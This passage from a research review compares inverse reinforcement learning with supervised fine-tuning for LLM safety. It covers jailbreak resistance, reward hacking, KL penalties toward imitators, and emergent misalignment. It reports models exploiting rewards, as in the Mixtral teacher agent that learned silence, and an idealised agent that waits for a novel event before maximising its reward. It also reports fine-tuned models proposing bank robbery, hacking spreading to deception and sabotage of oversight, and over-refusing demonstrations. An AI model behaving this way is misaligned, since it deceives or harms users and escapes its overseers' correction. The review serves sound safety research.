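$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta)} \cdot \frac{\sigma(\bar R_{\text{filtered}})}{\sigma(\bar R)}$$

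Here $\delta$ measures how much the model's answer differs in meaning from the demonstration, and $\bar\delta$ is the average for the category. $\bar R$ is the category's average gap in reward between demonstrations and the model's answers, and the filtered version leaves out extreme gaps. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

These weights can't vary much within a category, because the second factor is the same for every prompt in it and the first has a narrow range. If the average difference is 0.3, the first factor is 0.87 for a prompt that the model answers just like the demonstration and 1.27 for one with a completely different answer ($\delta=1$). Cheng and colleagues also explain the weights inconsistently, describing the heavily weighted prompts as easy in one section and hard in another.

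The table gives their main results. StrongReject measures how well a model withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training), and the best score is 1. The WildChat column gives the percentage of highly toxic prompts the model refused, and GSM8K is accuracy on school maths. STAIR is a rival method that rewards safety-aware reasoning steps.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: StrongReject | WildChat | GSM8K | Qwen 2 7B: StrongReject | WildChat | GSM8K |
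|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 47.9 | 85.6 | 0.38 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| SFT | 0.47 | 50.7 | 72.0 | 0.50 | 58.5 | 82.3 |
| DPO | 0.51 | 54.8 | 84.2 | 0.50 | 66.2 | 81.4 |
| GRPO without an inferred reward | 0.81 | 55.6 | 82.4 | 0.52 | 56.1 | 82.9 |
| STAIR | 0.88 | 69.9 | 87.6 | 0.85 | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| Inferred rewards, no weights | 0.89 | 67.5 | 87.1 | 0.60 | 72.0 | 87.1 |
| DR-IRL | 0.94 | 74.2 | 88.1 | 0.88 | 81.5 | 89.7 |

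DR-IRL has the best score in every column, and its maths accuracy rises slightly while SFT's falls. On Llama, the inferred rewards account for about two thirds of the gain over GRPO on StrongReject. On Qwen, they account for 8 points and the weights for another 28. That is a large effect for weights that can vary so little, so something else may have differed between those two runs.

A bigger difficulty is that the other methods trained on different data, assembled from three preference datasets, so the table doesn't compare copying the refusals with inferring a reward from them. A follow-up with 3-billion-parameter models is better evidence because it gave SFT, DPO and GRPO the same data and computing budget as DR-IRL. DR-IRL's StrongReject score was 4 to 5 points above GRPO's, the next best.

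Using a separate reward model for each of the seven categories helped little. Llama scored 0.936 on StrongReject with seven reward models and 0.918 with a single one, which needed about 100 GPU-hours instead of 120.

Cheng and colleagues also attacked the Llama model with three automated jailbreak methods. Against one of them, DRA, the refusal rate rose from 26% for the original model to 65%. Against the other two, it rose from 57% to 97% and from 56% to 59%, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which result belongs to which attack. The defence is useful but far from secure, since the model still did not refuse 41% of the attempts in one attack.

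None of these tests shows how often the model refuses harmless requests. Every demonstration is a refusal of a prompt meant to be harmful, so a reward for refusing everything fits the demonstrations as well as a reward for refusing only harmful requests. The two rewards differ on harmless requests, such as how to kill the weeds in a driveway. One of the benchmarks, XSTest, was built to detect exaggerated caution, but Cheng and colleagues count a higher refusal rate on it as better. The maths scores show only that the model still answers questions that look nothing like the training prompts.

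Some of the demonstrations are also poor. The model that wrote them refused to respond to the claim that rural children are less clever than city children, citing a "language barrier" and calling the question off topic. It also refused to discuss a remark that men, too, often face unfair treatment. Inverse reinforcement learning treats these refusals as expert answers. The reward models ranked the prepared refusal above another reply 91% of the time, compared with about 81% for an OpenAI reward model, but agreement with such refusals is a weak measure of judgment. A model trained with SFT on the same data would learn the same faults, so they are a reason to improve the demonstrations, not to prefer either method.

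An example from Wiliński and colleagues suggests that SFT may account for most of the improvement in refusals. A child asked about using a pipe and then an animal as a weapon. The original Qwen model objected and then suggested using the pipe as a baton, spear or club. After SFT, it refused and recommended talking to a trusted adult. Further training with PARED kept the refusal and improved the answer with ideas such as exercise and writing the feelings down, but SFT had already removed the dangerous advice.

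There is decent evidence that models of up to 8 billion parameters can produce fewer harmful answers after training on inferred rewards. There is only slight evidence that the reduction comes from inferring the reward rather than from the choice of data.

### Reward hacking and the penalties meant to prevent it

The evidence on reward hacking is more informative because several groups ran controlled comparisons. In both PARED and GAD, answers grew much longer when the discriminator was frozen before training, but not when it kept learning. VARL, which also updates its discriminator during training, kept cheating rare on Countdown-Code. So an inferred reward can resist hacking, provided it keeps up with the policy. Wiliński and colleagues caution that the policy is still optimising a proxy, so the usual risk of over-optimisation remains.

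Developers often add a penalty or bonus to the training objective as a second safeguard. Maximum-entropy IRL includes a bonus for varied output, which Shi and colleagues and rePIRL both used. This bonus might stop a policy from repeatedly exploiting a flaw in the reward.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested that hope in ordinary RLHF, with a fixed reward model learned from human preferences. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and replaced the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The two versions of the reward for an answer $y$ are

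$$r + \beta\,(\log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r - \frac{\beta \log \pi}{|y|}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the whole answer. The division by the length $|y|$ stops the model from collecting a larger bonus just by writing more.

Suppose the policy has drifted into writing a strange 50-token summary, to which it assigns a log-probability of −50 and the reference policy assigns −500. The KL version subtracts $450\beta$ from the reward. The entropy version adds $\beta$, because the summary is still somewhat unlikely under the policy. The entropy formula doesn't include the reference policy, so it can't measure how strange the summary is. Çağatan and Akgün describe this as the lack of a restoring force.

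At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where training with the KL penalty was stable, all three sizes of model over-optimised the reward at every weight on the entropy bonus. Slower training helped the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model gave similar results without the bonus, so the bonus was not what kept its training stable. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at every setting and never beat its SFT starting point. Entropy rose as the policy exploited the reward in the over-optimised runs, and fell in the stable ones.

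The researchers then reversed the sign of the bonus, so that training penalised variety. This prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but nothing they tried prevented it in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They ran each setting once, on a single task, and they present the link between entropy and hacking as a correlation. The middle-sized model did worst, which could be partly chance. They also used a fixed reward, so the results are weak evidence about methods that refit the reward during training. They do show that a bonus for variety shouldn't be counted as a safeguard.

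### A KL penalty towards an imitator

Unlike an entropy bonus, a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference policy, but how well this restrains it depends on the reference, which is usually an imitator itself. Cohen and colleagues point out that a KL penalty towards an imitator of trusted people restrains a policy less than one towards the people themselves. An imitator can't know everything its demonstrators would refuse to do, especially in a situation it has never seen, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take. Even if that probability is only one in 1,000, a policy that always takes the action incurs a penalty of just 0.07 at $\beta=0.01$.

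They prove a version of this for an idealised Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, the proof builds a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts that the demonstrators will maximise the agent's reward. The twin's program needs a few more bits to describe the event, the reward and a search for the best policy. Past data can't lower the twin's weight relative to the original, since the event has never occurred. If the twin is 20 bits longer, the imitator must therefore give it about a millionth of the original's weight.

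So an agent that waits for the event can then switch to maximising its reward with a total KL divergence of only about 14, however long it keeps doing so. More demonstrations barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of data.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesians, so an experiment tested for the effect in Mixtral, an open model close to the state of the art at the time. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, with Mixtral writing the student's lines. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The KL budget for the whole conversation, measured against the untuned Mixtral, was fixed at 10 or 20.

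With a KL budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher sent an empty line, the student tended to do the same, and the classifier scored this as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, because Mixtral also predicted continued silence once both parties had been silent for a while. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the 256-token limit. With a budget of 10, it did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the 20-budget agent's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-budget agent's in 85%.

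A KL divergence of 10 corresponds to a behaviour that the reference model, Mixtral, gives a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". Mixtral gave this behaviour more probability than its training data would justify, because the pattern is simple. Someone sampling from Mixtral directly would almost never see it. Optimisation found it because it increased the reward, and this is the clearest evidence that an imitator can be safer than the same imitator optimised for a reward.

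When conversations were longer but the total KL budget stayed the same, the share of silent replies was as high or higher, even though the budget per token was smaller. A developer who tracks the average KL divergence per token could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

A discriminator trained on transcripts of real teachers would soon learn to recognise a silent one, so continuing to train the reward would probably have worked better in this experiment than using a fixed classifier. But the main problem described by the theorem would remain, because if an event is missing from the demonstrations, the discriminator has no examples of how people behave after it either.

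Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the reference. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrators that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true description of the demonstrators is among the plausible hypotheses, a KL limit measured against this imitator is at least as strict as one measured against the demonstrators. Requests for help become rarer over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the researchers accept that this approach would limit how far a model could surpass people.

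### When copying spreads bad behaviour

These results make plain imitation look like the cautious choice, assuming the model stays close to the behaviour it imitates. Work on emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad examples produces harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects, shows that this isn't guaranteed.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers from a single field, such as health, law, car maintenance or maths. They then asked the model 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When someone wanted money quickly, a model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers in the same fields had no such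 effect. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more harmful responses than absurd ones did, which is a problem for developers because subtle errors are harder to catch when checking the data.

This is an example of non-identifiability in SFT. The bad car advice could come from a model that is mistaken about cars or from one that is trying to harm its user, and training moved the weights some way towards the second. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found internal features that correspond to malicious characters and became more active after training. Strengthening one of these features, which they call a toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

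The effect has limits. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports fine-tuning two open models on three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary chat as half of the training data. Only one of the six models became clearly misaligned, giving harmful answers 18% of the time (±8 points). *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but that synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. Many demonstration sets in IRL research consist of synthetic answers, though nobody wrote them to be harmful. In at least one case, the damage was also easy to undo, as about 200 harmless examples restored GPT-4o's normal behaviour after it had learned from insecure code.

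IRL would avoid this problem only if a model learned less of the unwanted lesson from a reward than from examples, and the OpenAI study gives some reason to doubt that. The team also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one field. Misbehaviour spread to other subjects in many of these runs, although the model received only scores for its answers, not examples of bad ones. Some of its reasoning traces mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. The researchers conclude that general misalignment must be easy to specify, since so little information was enough to produce it.

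They did find one difference between the two kinds of training. Under SFT, a version of the model without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, but under reinforcement learning it became much more misaligned. They suggest that on-policy methods depend more on the model's initial behavior because the model learns from its own answers. If so, starting from a well-behaved model would protect IRL more than SFT, but this is a guess based on experiments with one family of models and a hand-written grader.

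Reward hacking may spread in the same way. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute describe an Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack coding tasks then misbehaved in other settings. The OpenAI team found that reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment. Either result makes reward hacking a more serious risk for IRL, because a policy that exploits an inferred reward may also learn to misbehave in other ways.

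As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have given SFT and IRL the same flawed demonstrations and compared how far the damage spreads. The nearest evidence is VARL's result with cheating demonstrations, which tested the model on the same task it had trained on. Theory doesn't favour either side. Swamy and colleagues argue that a learned reward generalises well because good rewards are often simple, but with bad demonstrations, simplicity could spread the damage further. "Give harmful answers" is a simpler rule than "give wrong answers about cars and good ones about everything else", and training a discriminator only on questions about cars wouldn't push it towards the narrower rule. Developers can reduce the risk by adding good demonstrations on other subjects, which also helped in the experiments with SFT.
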